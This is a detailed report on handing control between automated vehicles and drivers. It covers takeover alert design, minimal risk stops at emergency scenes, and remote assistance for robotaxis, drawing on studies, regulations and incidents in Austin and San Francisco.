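Early notices can make drivers less responsive to later ones, because most notices will not lead to a takeover. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz demonstrated this "cry-wolf effect" in experiments published in 1984. He warned people of an electric shock, let them pay to weaken it by pressing a pedal, and then cancelled the shock. After repeated cancellations, fewer people pressed the pedal, and those who did pressed it later and less often.

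Zhang and colleagues saw signs in their simulator that needless notices make drivers prepare less for a takeover. After such notices, drivers kept looking up but prepared their hands and feet less. They prepared more after a notice that had led to a real takeover. By the third notice, none of the four drivers who had never needed to take over moved a foot towards the brake, while all four who had already taken over twice did. With so few drivers in each group, the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

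Participants in the experiment also had good reason to take the notices seriously, because two of the five led to a real takeover. A car on the road might issue dozens of needless notices for each useful one, so drivers' preparation could decline much more.

There is some evidence that drivers forgive an alert they can understand. In a study by Lees and Lee, summarised by Zhang and colleagues, drivers braked more often for collision alarms triggered by a real but harmless event, such as a pedestrian who waits at the kerb and then decides not to cross, than for alarms with no visible cause. By the same reasoning, a notice about flashing lights should do little damage if the driver looks up and sees a police car, even if nobody is directing traffic, but more if a reflection triggered it.

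For this reason, the early notice should be mild and the takeover request rare. A detector can then trigger the notice on weak evidence without drivers learning to ignore the request. The two also need clearly different sounds, since drivers who hear the same beep for both will probably learn to treat both as optional.

### What the message should contain

A "Take over" alert gets the driver's hands on the wheel, but the driver still has to find out why it was issued. At a crash scene, a driver who looks up and sees a red light might stop without noticing a police officer waving traffic across the centre line.

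A takeover alert seems to work better if it briefly names the reason for the takeover. Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation*, cite an experiment by Wright and colleagues that compared three spoken messages. Drivers were more likely to avoid a crash after hearing "crosswalk ahead" than after "take over control". They also did better with "crosswalk ahead" than with the longer "crosswalk ahead, scan for pedestrians".

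Matsuo and colleagues then tested explanations with 45 young drivers in a simulator. One group heard only "Take over!", another heard the cause as well, such as "Thick fog, take over!", and a third also heard an explanation after switching the automation back on. The explanation described the limit the car had reached, such as being unable to recognise lanes when visibility was below 40 metres.

After eight takeover requests, the automation switched off without warning as the car approached a sharp curve. Drivers who had heard the explanations took over significantly earlier than those who had heard only "Take over!", and they had the fewest collisions. Naming the cause alone made no significant difference to timing. When drivers were later tested on what the car could and could not do, the median scores were 9 out of 13 for the plain request, 12 with the cause and 13 with the explanation.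 The extra speech did not raise the drivers' reported workload.

This is one of the few results suggesting that an alert can reduce the harm of silent failures, by teaching drivers where the car's limits are. It may not carry over well to encounters with police officers. The drivers met the same two limits repeatedly within two hours, but a car owner may go months between encounters and forget the lesson. The drivers also had no other task, so they may have been watching the road, whereas a driver reading a book would not have seen the curve coming.

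A car can also show the driver where the problem is or what to do about it. Eriksson and colleagues had 25 people play a game while a simulated car drove at 110 km/h towards a much slower vehicle. The seat vibrated 12 seconds before the car would have hit the vehicle, and the driver had to overtake or, if faster cars were coming up in the left lane, brake. In some runs, the windscreen also showed one of three images: a blue sphere around the slow vehicle, a coloured strip showing whether the left lane was free, or an arrow showing the correct manoeuvre.

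None of the images made drivers look up or start steering sooner. The strip and the arrow improved drivers' decisions, but the sphere led to worse decisions when the left lane was free, because more drivers braked needlessly. Highlighting a hazard can evidently draw attention to it without helping the driver decide what to do.

The arrow is the most tempting option, but it is also the most dangerous at a crash scene because it could direct the driver into oncoming traffic if it points the wrong way. In the experiment the arrow was always correct, and drivers who saw it turned their heads less, possibly because they were checking the left lane less. A car that requests a takeover because it cannot interpret an officer's gesture cannot reliably determine where the arrow should point. It should therefore show what it has detected, such as a police car and a person standing in the road, and leave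 the choice of path to the driver.

Other findings are mixed. *Ozone* (2026) reports that a takeover-assistance display reduced variation in the car's heading by 22% and raised the success rate of emergency takeovers by about 8%. Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, compared eight displays in an online study of 225 people. Participants rated the information favourably, but abstract information did not improve their measured awareness of the situation, so drivers' approval is weak evidence that a message works.

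A clear disadvantage of speech is that it takes time. Matsuo and colleagues used messages that lasted two seconds without the cause and four with it, each spoken twice. At 100 km/h, a car travels 56 metres in the extra two seconds. A beep or vibration at the start lets the driver begin responding before the message ends. In two studies that Matsuo and colleagues summarise, drivers preferred a beep with speech to a beep alone but did not respond significantly faster to it.

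### A staged alert for the crash scene

The draft sequence below is for a Level 3 car approaching the crash at 50 km/h. It assumes the car can detect flashing lights from 200 metres and a person standing in the road from 120 metres. No one has tested the whole sequence.

| Distance to the wrecks | Trigger | Alert to the driver | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 metres | Flashing lights | Soft tone, paused video and "Emergency lights ahead, please watch the road" | Slows gently to 30 km/h |
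| 120 metres | A person standing in the road near the lights | Double beep, seat vibration and "Police ahead, take over" | Holds 30 km/h |
| 87 metres | No response after 4 seconds | Louder, faster beeps and a tug of the seat belt | Holds 30 km/h |
| 37 metres | No response after 10 seconds | Continuous alarm | Begins to stop |

The notice at 200 metres relies on a single cue, so the driver only has to look up. If the lights belong to a police car parked at the kerb, a driver watching a film misses only a few seconds of it and can see what triggered the notice. After the notice, the car slows at 1 m/s² and reaches 30 km/h in 5.6 seconds. The request comes about two seconds later, nearly eight seconds after the notice. This is more than twice the average time that drivers in the pedestrian-crossing experiment took to start moving their feet.

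The takeover request uses sound and vibration because the driver may have gone back to the tablet. "Police ahead" is short, lets the driver know what to look for, and does little harm if the person turns out to be a firefighter. The same words should appear in the instrument cluster and on the windscreen, without an arrow. At 30 km/h, the driver has 14 seconds before reaching the wrecks, but less than nine at 50 km/h.

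Under the skewed distribution of takeover times used earlier, about 15% of drivers would not have responded after four seconds, and about one in 500 would not have responded after ten. The early notice should reduce both figures, but the distribution does not cover drivers who are asleep or ill. The belt tug comes only at four seconds because it is unpleasant, and drivers who felt it often might switch the system off.

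Once the driver has passed the crash and switched the automation back on, the car should play a brief explanation: "This car cannot follow hand signals from police." The message will barely distract the driver at that point, and it might prompt them to take over without being asked next time.

The draft depends on the car detecting the lights early. If a lorry hides them until the car is 60 metres away, there is no time for a mild notice. The car should then go straight to the request and brake at once.

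### Confirming who is driving

A handover can fail even when the driver responds, because the driver may be mistaken about whether they or the car is driving. Researchers call this mode confusion. It is more dangerous when the driver thinks the car is still steering after the system has switched off.

In *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*, Kim (2024) observed mode confusion on the road in a vehicle with several levels of automation. In an online survey, Kim also found that drivers had no common understanding of what happens to the automation after they intervene. Some may expect touching the brake to pause the system, while others may expect it to turn the system off. At the crash, a driver might brake to get a better look at the officer and then reach down to put the tablet away, leaving nobody steering.

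Drivers can also take over by accident, as happened before many of the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA classified. In the simulator that Matsuo and colleagues used, a torque of 5 newton metres on the wheel switched the automation off. On a wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, that is roughly the force of a 2.7 kg weight hanging from the side of the rim, which a driver's resting arm could produce. A higher threshold would prevent some accidental takeovers but make it harder for a driver to swerve around a firefighter.

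A button on the wheel signals intent more clearly, and simulators often use one. But a driver can press it by reflex without looking up. Requiring two signs, such as a hand on the wheel and a deliberate steering movement, would filter out more mistakes. Firm braking should probably always work immediately, since a driver who brakes hard may have seen something the car has missed.

Even two signs confirm only that the driver has taken control, not that they are ready to drive well. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that hands on the wheel and eyes on the road are only weakly related to a safe takeover.

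The car should immediately confirm any action that ends automated driving with a distinct sound, a change of colour around the wheel and the words "You are driving". If the driver's input was too weak to end automated driving, the takeover request should continue. If the car went silent instead, the driver might not know whether they had taken over or the car was still driving.

### Sharing control instead of switching

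An abrupt switch leaves the driver to steer alone in the seconds when their steering is worst. The car could instead reduce its assistance gradually, for example by continuing to apply a light force to the steering wheel. Matsuo and colleagues describe one such system, which reduced errors during the takeover by pushing back through the wheel when the driver steered towards an obstacle.

In two simulator experiments, Maggi (2022) compared handovers with different amounts of steering assistance. Drivers were generally more engaged with the steering when they had started the handover themselves than when the car had. The experiments covered only non-critical handovers, so they are weak evidence about handovers at a crash scene.

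Another approach helps only drivers who are about to make a mistake. Sun and colleagues built a model that predicts how well a person will drive in the first seconds after a takeover. It represents three human limits: errors in judging distance, a strong reaction to objects that approach quickly, and the delay between deciding and acting. As the driver steers and brakes, the model updates its estimate of each limit and predicts where the car will go next.

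In a test with 41 people, the updating model identified more hazardous takeovers, and identified them earlier, than versions that did not update. That could let a car correct a bad steering movement without interfering with a good one. But prediction over such short periods is hard. In another study that Sun and colleagues cite, a model that had to tell good control from bad within three seconds achieved an F1 score of only 64%, despite using several physiological measures.

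When an officer at the crash directs a driver across the solid centre line, shared control that gently holds the car in its lane will resist the driver's steering. The driver may feel the wheel push back and hesitate, or think they have misread the signal. The assistance should therefore damp sudden, excessive steering without pulling the car back towards the lane.

Gradual handovers can also make mode confusion worse, because for several seconds neither the car nor the driver is fully in control. UN Regulation 157 limits this risk by prohibiting an automatic switch to a less automated system. A reasonable compromise is to make the driver responsible from a single, clearly announced moment and let the car limit only extreme driver inputs for about the next ten seconds.

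## Stopping when nobody takes over

If the driver never responds, or there is no driver, the vehicle has to stop by itself. This is usually the safest thing it can do on an ordinary road, but at an emergency scene it may stop in front of an ambulance. Moving it out of the way can then injure someone if the vehicle has misread its surroundings.

### From the trigger to moving again

Engineers call the braking and steering that bring a vehicle to the minimal risk condition a "minimal risk manoeuvre". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the steps for vehicles that need no driver. The Commission has since amended it, but the original text gives this sequence:

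1. The vehicle reaches the edge of its operating domain, has a failure that prevents it from driving, or is involved in a crash.
2. It heads for the "safest possible place", given the traffic and the road.
3. It aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s², or harder after a severe failure.
4. It warns its passengers and other road users, for example with its hazard lights.
5. It alerts an operator on board or at a remote site, if it has one.
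6. It stays where it is until its own checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause has gone.

*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 possible triggers, from flash ice to passengers who interfere with the driving. The list includes crash scenes but not directions from a police officer, unless those count as "temporary external specifications". In a silent failure, the sequence may never start.

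The least settled step is choosing where to stop. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months of 30 July (United Nations, 2026). Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, gives four examples of where a vehicle might stop, without prescribing any of them: in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot.

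Stopping in lane is the quickest option and needs the least steering, but on a motorway other traffic may close in at 28 metres per second. Stopping on the shoulder is usually less risky, though the vehicle may have to change lanes to reach it, and at a crash the police may need the shoulder. Driving to an exit two kilometres away takes 90 seconds at 80 km/h, and the vehicle would be driving with whatever fault or uncertainty prompted the stop.

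A Level 3 car and a robotaxi have different options:

| | Level 3 car on a motorway | Robotaxi in a city |
|---|---|---|
| Before stopping | Asks the driver and normally waits at least 10 seconds | Can begin at once, or ask remote staff while it slows down |
| Where it can stop | In its lane or, if it can change lanes, on the shoulder | In its lane, at the kerb, in a side street or in a car park |
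| Who gets it moving again | The driver, if awake and well | Its own software, remote staff or someone who comes to it |
| Main danger once stopped | Fast traffic from behind | Blocking a street, sometimes along with other taxis |

The first version of UN Regulation 157 required a Level 3 car to stay in its lane while it stopped. According to GlobalAutoRegs, amendments in force since January 2023 added lane changes and new provisions on the stopping manoeuvre. The Level 3 car's biggest advantage is that it normally has a driver on board, who may have missed the request to take over but can still drive away a minute later.

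### Why a stopped vehicle is not always safer

All these rules assume that a stationary vehicle is safer than a moving one because it cannot run into anyone. But Tandon and colleagues point out that this also depends on everyone else being able to adapt to the stopped vehicle. Drivers on a quiet street can go round it, but at an emergency scene it may block the only lane an ambulance can use, and the people who would have to deal with it are treating casualties.

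A taxi that blocks an ambulance can still meet the European definition of the minimal risk condition, which requires only a stable stop that "reduces the risk of a crash". *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a vehicle which stops without assessing its surroundings has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre. This seems right, but it is hard to enforce while nobody has defined a bad place to stop. SAE notes in a comment on the draft UN rules, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that manufacturers would not have to report a stop in an unsafe location and that the draft does not define one.

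A stopped vehicle can also be hit. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) cites a study in which 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported in the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. This figure is only loosely relevant because it includes vehicles that were slowing down or waiting normally in traffic.

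Tandon and colleagues collected 11 incidents to show what goes wrong. They sorted them into failures of perception (what the vehicle detects), planning (what it decides to do) and control (how it carries that out), and put most of them under two headings.

| Type of failure | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control and planning | 3 | Repeated unplanned stops in San Francisco that blocked buses and streetcars |
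| Perception and planning | 2 | A taxi that blocked an ambulance in Austin |
| Perception and control | 2 | A vehicle that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco |
| Control | 2 | About ten taxis that stopped together in North Beach |
| Perception | 1 | Vehicles that drove through emergency scenes and into fallen wires |
| Planning | 1 | Taxis that pulled over in a storm and partly blocked a ramp |

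The researchers call their sample small. It comes from news reports, city documents and public hearings, and five of the 11 entries come from a single hearing in 2024. One entry involves a food delivery robot, and in a few the problem was that the vehicle kept moving. Without the vehicles' logs, sorting the incidents is largely guesswork, so an engineer could not use the results to decide which part of the software to fix first. The incidents are better evidence that stopping can do harm than of how often it does.

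California should soon have better data on these stops. Its new rules require companies to report every "immobilization", meaning a stop in a traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the vehicle or drives it away. Companies must also state how long the stop lasted and whether the vehicle blocked responders, stood on rail tracks or was one of several immobilized vehicles from the same company. Until now, the state has learned of such stops only from social media and the news.

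### Austin, March 2026

At 1:58 am on 1 March 2026, emergency services in Austin, Texas, received the first call about a gunman who killed three people and injured 15 in the city's nightlife district. About eight minutes later, a Waymo taxi stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance, according to testimony reported by The Austin Chronicle. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), drawing on a bystander's video, reports that the taxi was picking up a passenger nearby and ended up sideways across the road when it tried to make a U-turn. The ambulance took another route, and a police officer drove the taxi into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes.

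Officials told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the taxi on Nueces Street had no significant effect on patient care. The Austin Chronicle's account of an April council meeting describes a longer blockage a few minutes later, when four or five Waymos stood at Sixth and Guadalupe with ambulances backing up behind them. Firefighters and police tried to wave them on for several minutes while the traffic light went through several cycles. The taxis moved only after the responders contacted Waymo's remote staff.

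Tandon and colleagues treat the Nueces Street stop as fallback behaviour, but it is unclear whether the taxi had begun a minimal risk manoeuvre or was just stuck halfway through a turn. The difference matters for regulation because a rule about where to carry out the manoeuvre would not help with a vehicle that is still planning its route. Under California's definition, the taxi on Nueces Street would have counted as immobilised, because a person had to drive it away. The four or five taxis at Sixth and Guadalupe seem to have held up more ambulances, but they probably would not have counted, because advice from remote staff was enough to get them moving.

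### North Beach, August 2023

About ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach, a neighbourhood of narrow streets. They stood close together in the traffic lanes and could not clear the road. Tandon and colleagues take their account from the city's application asking regulators to reconsider the expansion of Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that ran the taxis. The account therefore comes from Cruise's opponent in a dispute. Cruise did not deny the stoppage and blamed it on mobile networks overloaded by a music festival. That month, after a series of incidents, the company agreed to halve its fleet.

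If Cruise's explanation is right, the taxis lost the connection they needed to get help and start moving again. One taxi stopped in a lane is a nuisance, but ten with the same fault can block traffic through a neighbourhood. A safety case that considers each vehicle separately would not cover this risk. Kröger and Brettin, who studied only private cars, mention a similar problem for fleets, which is that a shoulder with room for one stopped vehicle may not have room for several.

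### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle and fled. The Cruise vehicle hit her and stopped. It then moved off and dragged her 20 feet, according to the California State Assembly's paper. Cruise said in a recall filing the following month that its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and had tried to pull over out of traffic. California withdrew the company's driverless permit after claims that Cruise had paused its video of the crash before the dragging when showing it to officials.

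The vehicle dragged the person because it moved again after stopping, although Tandon and colleagues write that its sudden stop caused more harm. The software was moving the vehicle out of the way, which is what critics of in-lane stops ask for, but it had misinterpreted the crash and did not register that a person was underneath.

The case also shows a weakness in the European rule on resuming after a crash, under which the vehicle's own checks are sufficient. A vehicle that has misinterpreted a collision may well pass its own check. Kröger and Brettin note that an ISO standard always requires human involvement before a vehicle resumes normal operation. But pulling over may still count as part of the stop, so even that requirement might not have prevented the dragging. Engineers could address this by making a vehicle hold still after any contact with a person until someone has checked the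 scene.

### Alternatives to stopping in the lane

The simplest alternative is to stop earlier. In the alert sequence drafted above for a Level 3 car, the car begins to stop 37 metres from the wrecks and comes to rest about 28 metres short of them, in the lane that traffic behind it needs. If it had pulled over as soon as it detected the flashing lights at 200 metres, braking gently at 2 m/s² from 50 km/h, it would have stopped at the kerb about 150 metres away. But it would also pull over for many police cars that aren't blocking anything.

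A taxi company can do the same for its whole fleet by geofencing the scene. Austin expected Waymo to keep its taxis out of a roughly 1,000-foot radius around major emergencies. On the night of the shooting, the geofence was set late and covered a much smaller area.

A vehicle that has to stop near the scene can at least leave a corridor for emergency vehicles. Two cars side by side in the middle of 3.5-metre lanes leave about 1.6 metres between them, which is too narrow for an ambulance. If each moves to the outer edge of its lane, the gap grows to about 3 metres. German law already requires drivers to open such a corridor on motorways when traffic slows to walking pace, so the manoeuvre is well defined, but it works only if the drivers alongside also move over.

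A vehicle that reverses or turns away goes back along a road it has just driven and sensed, but people and equipment at an emergency scene may have moved since. In October 2025 a Waymo in Austin backed over a hose at a fire and got stuck when the hose filled with water. A U-turn is riskier for everyone else, because a vehicle that stops halfway blocks both directions.

Creeping forward under guidance is probably the most useful option once a vehicle has stopped in a bad place. The European regulation lets an operator ask a stopped vehicle to move to a better spot nearby at up to 6 km/h, with the automated system still driving. At that speed it would cover 30 metres in 18 seconds and could stop within half a metre. A low speed is not enough by itself, because at 6 km/h a vehicle would cover the 20 feet that the Cruise vehicle dragged a pedestrian in less than four seconds.

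### When moving is worse

Defenders of stopping can reasonably reply that a vehicle usually stops because it does not understand the scene or because something in it has failed, and that neither is a good condition for starting a new manoeuvre. Kröger and Brettin describe three ways that moving a car out of a motorway lane could make things worse: the remote operator's connection could drop halfway, the fault could make the car swerve into a faster lane, or drivers who have got used to a stationary car could be surprised when it moves. Their analysis is based on two brainstorming sessions with up to eight people and does not measure the risks, but all three possibilities are realistic. They conclude that an operator may sometimes have only unacceptable options.

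One way to choose between waiting and moving is to compare the harm from delay, which grows by the minute, with the immediate harm a bad move could do. As an invented example, suppose that each minute's delay to an ambulance counts as 1 unit of harm, hitting someone counts as 100, and a vehicle moving without help has a 3% chance of hitting someone. Moving then causes 3 units of harm on average, so the vehicle should wait if a person can sort out the problem within three minutes. If the chance is 0.5%, it should wait for no more than 30 seconds. With no ambulance or fast traffic behind it, waiting does very little harm and the vehicle should stay put.

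The facts that should decide are mostly ones that a vehicle or a remote operator could check:

| Fact about the scene | What it favours |
|---|---|
| The vehicle has hit someone, or a person may be under it | Staying still until someone has looked |
| Hoses, cables or people on foot are close by | Staying still until a person guides it |
| Steering, brakes or sensors are faulty | Staying, or the shortest possible move |
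| Fast traffic is approaching from behind | Reaching the shoulder, if the vehicle can still steer |
| An emergency vehicle needs the lane | Clearing the lane by the shortest route known to be free |
| Nobody can help for several minutes | Moving sooner, if the way is clear |

The possibility of a person underneath should override everything else in the table, including an ambulance waiting behind.

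Kröger and Brettin also suggest that an automated vehicle should not drive at all where a minimal risk manoeuvre would leave it in an unacceptable position. Applied to a whole road network, that might rule out many tunnels, bridges and motorways without shoulders. The rule is more practical when applied only to the next hundred metres. At the crash with the officer, if the car crosses the solid line and its confidence then falls too low to continue, it will stop on the wrong side of the road, facing the traffic the officer is holding back. It should therefore cross only if its sensors detect a clear way back into its own lane, and otherwise wait on its own side.

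## Getting help from remote staff and from police at the scene

A driverless taxi that stops at a crash because its software cannot interpret an officer's signals needs a person to get it moving. Remote staff can usually help within seconds. But in January 2026, a taxi that had correctly stopped drove past a school bus because a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. Three weeks earlier, during a power cut, so many taxis needed answers that some blocked streets for minutes. When remote help fails, police and firefighters have to move the vehicle themselves, often in the middle of an emergency.

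### From a question to a manoeuvre

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, asked seven developers of driverless vehicles how their remote staff work. Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Motional, Nuro, May Mobility and the trucking company Aurora all replied, and their letters are probably the fullest public account of remote assistance. The details differ between companies, but a request typically runs as follows:

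1. The automated driving system meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure. It stops, slows down or carries on with care.
2. It sends a remote centre its camera images, with a question or a plan for approval.
3. Software assigns the request to a free member of staff. At Waymo, that person must hold a certificate for that type of request.
4. The staff member looks at the scene and answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path.
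5. The vehicle checks the advice against what its sensors now detect, and follows, delays or rejects it.
6. The staff member returns to the pool and waits for a request from another vehicle.

The vehicle steers and brakes throughout. It may also resolve the question itself before anyone answers, and Waymo states in its letter that this happens with the vast majority of requests.

*Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the job of remote staff to that of a dispatcher advising a human truck driver. Waymo rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish, because its staff deal with a vehicle only when it sends a request. Remote assistance of this kind therefore cannot catch a silent failure, in which the vehicle needs help but sends no request.

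In an example from Motional, a vehicle stops in a crowded pick-up area and proposes a plan, and the remote agent approves it or suggests two lane changes to get round the blockage. At an emergency scene, the agent can also direct the vehicle to move, or to stop while someone assesses the situation. If remote advice cannot solve the problem, the vehicle stays where it is and Motional may send staff to it.

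### Remote driving

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* treats anyone who does even part of the driving from a distance in real time as a remote driver. Of the seven companies, only Tesla says its staff may do this. Tesla's letter describes remote driving as a last resort, after staff have tried smaller commands such as a short nudge forwards or backwards. Staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph. They do this to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it.

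Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool that comes close. If a taxi stops in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained staff member can prompt it to roll forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

Aurora built its trucks so that they cannot accept remote steering or braking, and argues that this also keeps hackers from driving them. The argument is strongest for a heavy truck at motorway speed. An attacker could do much less harm with a taxi that remote staff can drive only from a near standstill, at up to 10 mph. Letting staff move that taxi could also help an ambulance crew a good deal.

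### Delays on the connection

The senator's findings appeared in March as *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. They include the time a signal takes to travel one way between vehicle and staff, in milliseconds:

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 | Not published |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 | Not published |
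| Nuro | 200 | Not published |
| Motional | 300 to the agent, 80 back | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not published | Not published |

Such delays are serious for remote driving. With a delay of 300 milliseconds in each direction, the driver sees an old picture and the car receives the command late, which adds 0.6 seconds to the driver's own reaction time. In 0.6 seconds, a car travels 8 metres at 30 mph but only 2.7 metres at 10 mph, which is a good reason for Tesla's speed limit.

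Senator Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a comparable figure for remote assistance. The office is especially worried about Waymo's staff in the Philippines, who make up about half of those on duty. Using them instead of US staff adds about 0.2 seconds to a full exchange. Waymo says the whole exchange, including the time to look and answer, takes "a matter of seconds", so the added delay makes little difference to most requests.

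The time a remote agent takes to respond can still make the advice out of date. An officer can change from "go" to "stop" in a second, while the agent may take ten seconds to study the scene and reply. Staff could guard against this by watching until the taxi has passed the officer, but that would keep them occupied for much longer.

### How often staff step in

None of the seven companies would tell the senator how often its staff intervene. Waymo calls the figures trade secrets, and May Mobility says they would not be comparable between companies and could be misleading.

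Waymo also argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of its software, because the cars resolve most of them alone and send some even when they could confidently proceed. That is fair, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's driving plan. A count of those sessions would exclude every request that the vehicle resolved by itself.

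Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. These are shares of a total that may itself have risen or fallen.

Waymo's staffing puts a very loose upper limit on how often its vehicles receive remote help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance staff are on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 vehicles that drive more than four million miles a week. If each request took 30 seconds and staff never paused, 70 people could answer 1.4 million requests a week, or about one for every three miles driven. The real rate must be lower, but the published figures are not enough to tell whether it is one request every 10 miles or one every 1,000.

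In March, Markey's office announced a bill that would set standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff, for connection delays, and for reporting. The most useful part for judging how much these vehicles depend on people would be a required count of interventions that changed what the vehicle did.

### What a vehicle can check for itself

All seven companies say poor advice is not dangerous, because the automated system keeps control of the vehicle and can reject it. Zoox wrote to the senator that even if its staff were looking at old images, the vehicle would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo says it tests this ability with every new software version.

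Some evidence supports the claim. In a 2024 Waymo video, a remote assistant suggests a path, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter it. The testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme in 2025 and spent several days at a remote centre. Waymo reports that the auditors found its practices consistent with the industry's guideline and confirmed that its staff were assisting rather than driving.

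The cyclist is an easy case, though, because sensors can detect a person or a car in the proposed path whatever the remote assistant says. Sensors help much less with interpreting a situation, and a vehicle often requests advice because its software could not do that. Suppose a remote assistant wrongly tells a taxi that an officer is waving it on. The taxi can still brake for an oncoming car, but it cannot independently determine that the officer meant someone else.

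### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 am, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. Because the road has no central divider, Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the incident, largely from the cameras on the bus. An empty Waymo taxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The taxi sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car drove by before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The taxi then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. A car behind the taxi did the same,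 and nobody was hurt.

The NTSB is still investigating and has not determined a probable cause or said why the agent answered "No". The images may have been poor, or the agent may have looked too briefly. Waymo measures its agents partly on how long they take, which could encourage haste, but nothing published suggests that it did so here.

Markey's office asked whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information and whether the agent held a US driving licence, but neither problem probably explains the mistake. The agent was in Michigan, where Waymo's typical delay is 150 milliseconds, and the stop arms were out both before and after the agent answered. Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licences applies to its staff abroad. Moving all remote assistance to the United States would therefore probably not have prevented this mistake.

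The question may have been part of the problem because it combined two facts. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Two separate questions would have made an error easier to notice, especially if the software had already detected a bus with fairly high confidence.

Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, so the agent's error was not unusual. But the taxi had already stopped, and it would have stayed within the law if nobody had answered its request for help. On Koopman's reading of the industry guideline, poor remote advice should at worst delay a passenger. In Austin, it led a correctly stopped taxi to pass the bus, which was illegal and potentially dangerous.

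A human check reduces risk only if the person is right more often than the vehicle's cautious default. For a stopped school bus, the default delays the vehicle by perhaps a minute. If agents answered such questions correctly 99% of the time (an invented figure), they would still be wrong about one in every 100 active buses referred to them. Asking a second agent would cut this to one in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but two people looking at the same poor image will often make the same mistake.

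A better rule might let the taxi act on the answer "stop" at once, but require a second opinion before it passes something its own software classes as a possible order to stop. This would work for an officer's raised hand as well as for a school bus. It would also take more staff time and keep some taxis waiting needlessly, so it makes most sense where a wrong "go" could kill someone.

The incident on East Oltorf Street was one of several involving Waymos and school buses. NHTSA had opened an inquiry in October 2025 into Waymos passing school buses, and in December Waymo notified the agency of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. Two days after the East Oltorf Street incident, the Austin school district reported another, involving a bus on a route for children with special needs.

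### When a thousand vehicles ask at once

A remote centre can have enough staff for an ordinary day and far too few for a bad one. The time needed to clear a group of simultaneous requests is roughly:

time = number of requests × time per request ÷ number of staff

With 70 people and 30 seconds per request, Waymo's staff could clear 140 requests a minute. If 1,000 taxis, a third of the fleet in February, all sent a request at the same moment, the last would get its answer after about seven minutes and the average one after more than three and a half. Seven minutes is a long time for a vehicle to stand in front of a fire station. The result depends heavily on how long each answer takes:

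| Time per request | Requests cleared per minute | Wait for the last of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 420 | 2.4 minutes |
| 30 seconds | 140 | 7.1 minutes |
| 1 minute | 70 | 14 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 35 | 29 minutes |

An agent who watches a taxi until it has passed an officer might easily spend a minute or two on it. The calculation also assumes that all 70 people can handle every request. Fewer would be available for the difficult ones, because only a specialist team in the United States handles collisions and contact with the police for Waymo.

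The queue also keeps growing if requests arrive faster than staff can clear them. Suppose 1,000 taxis each reach a dark traffic light every two minutes, which makes 500 encounters a minute. Seventy people who each take 30 seconds per request can clear 140 requests a minute, so they will fall behind if the taxis ask for help at more than 28% of encounters.

Hiring enough remote staff for the worst case would be expensive. A company would need 500 people on duty to clear 1,000 requests in one minute, and most of them would normally have little to do. Zoox's cheaper method is to monitor how busy its remote staff are and take vehicles out of service when the staff are overloaded. This works if demand builds up gradually, but in a sudden emergency the vehicles are already on the road.

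### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of Waymos stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

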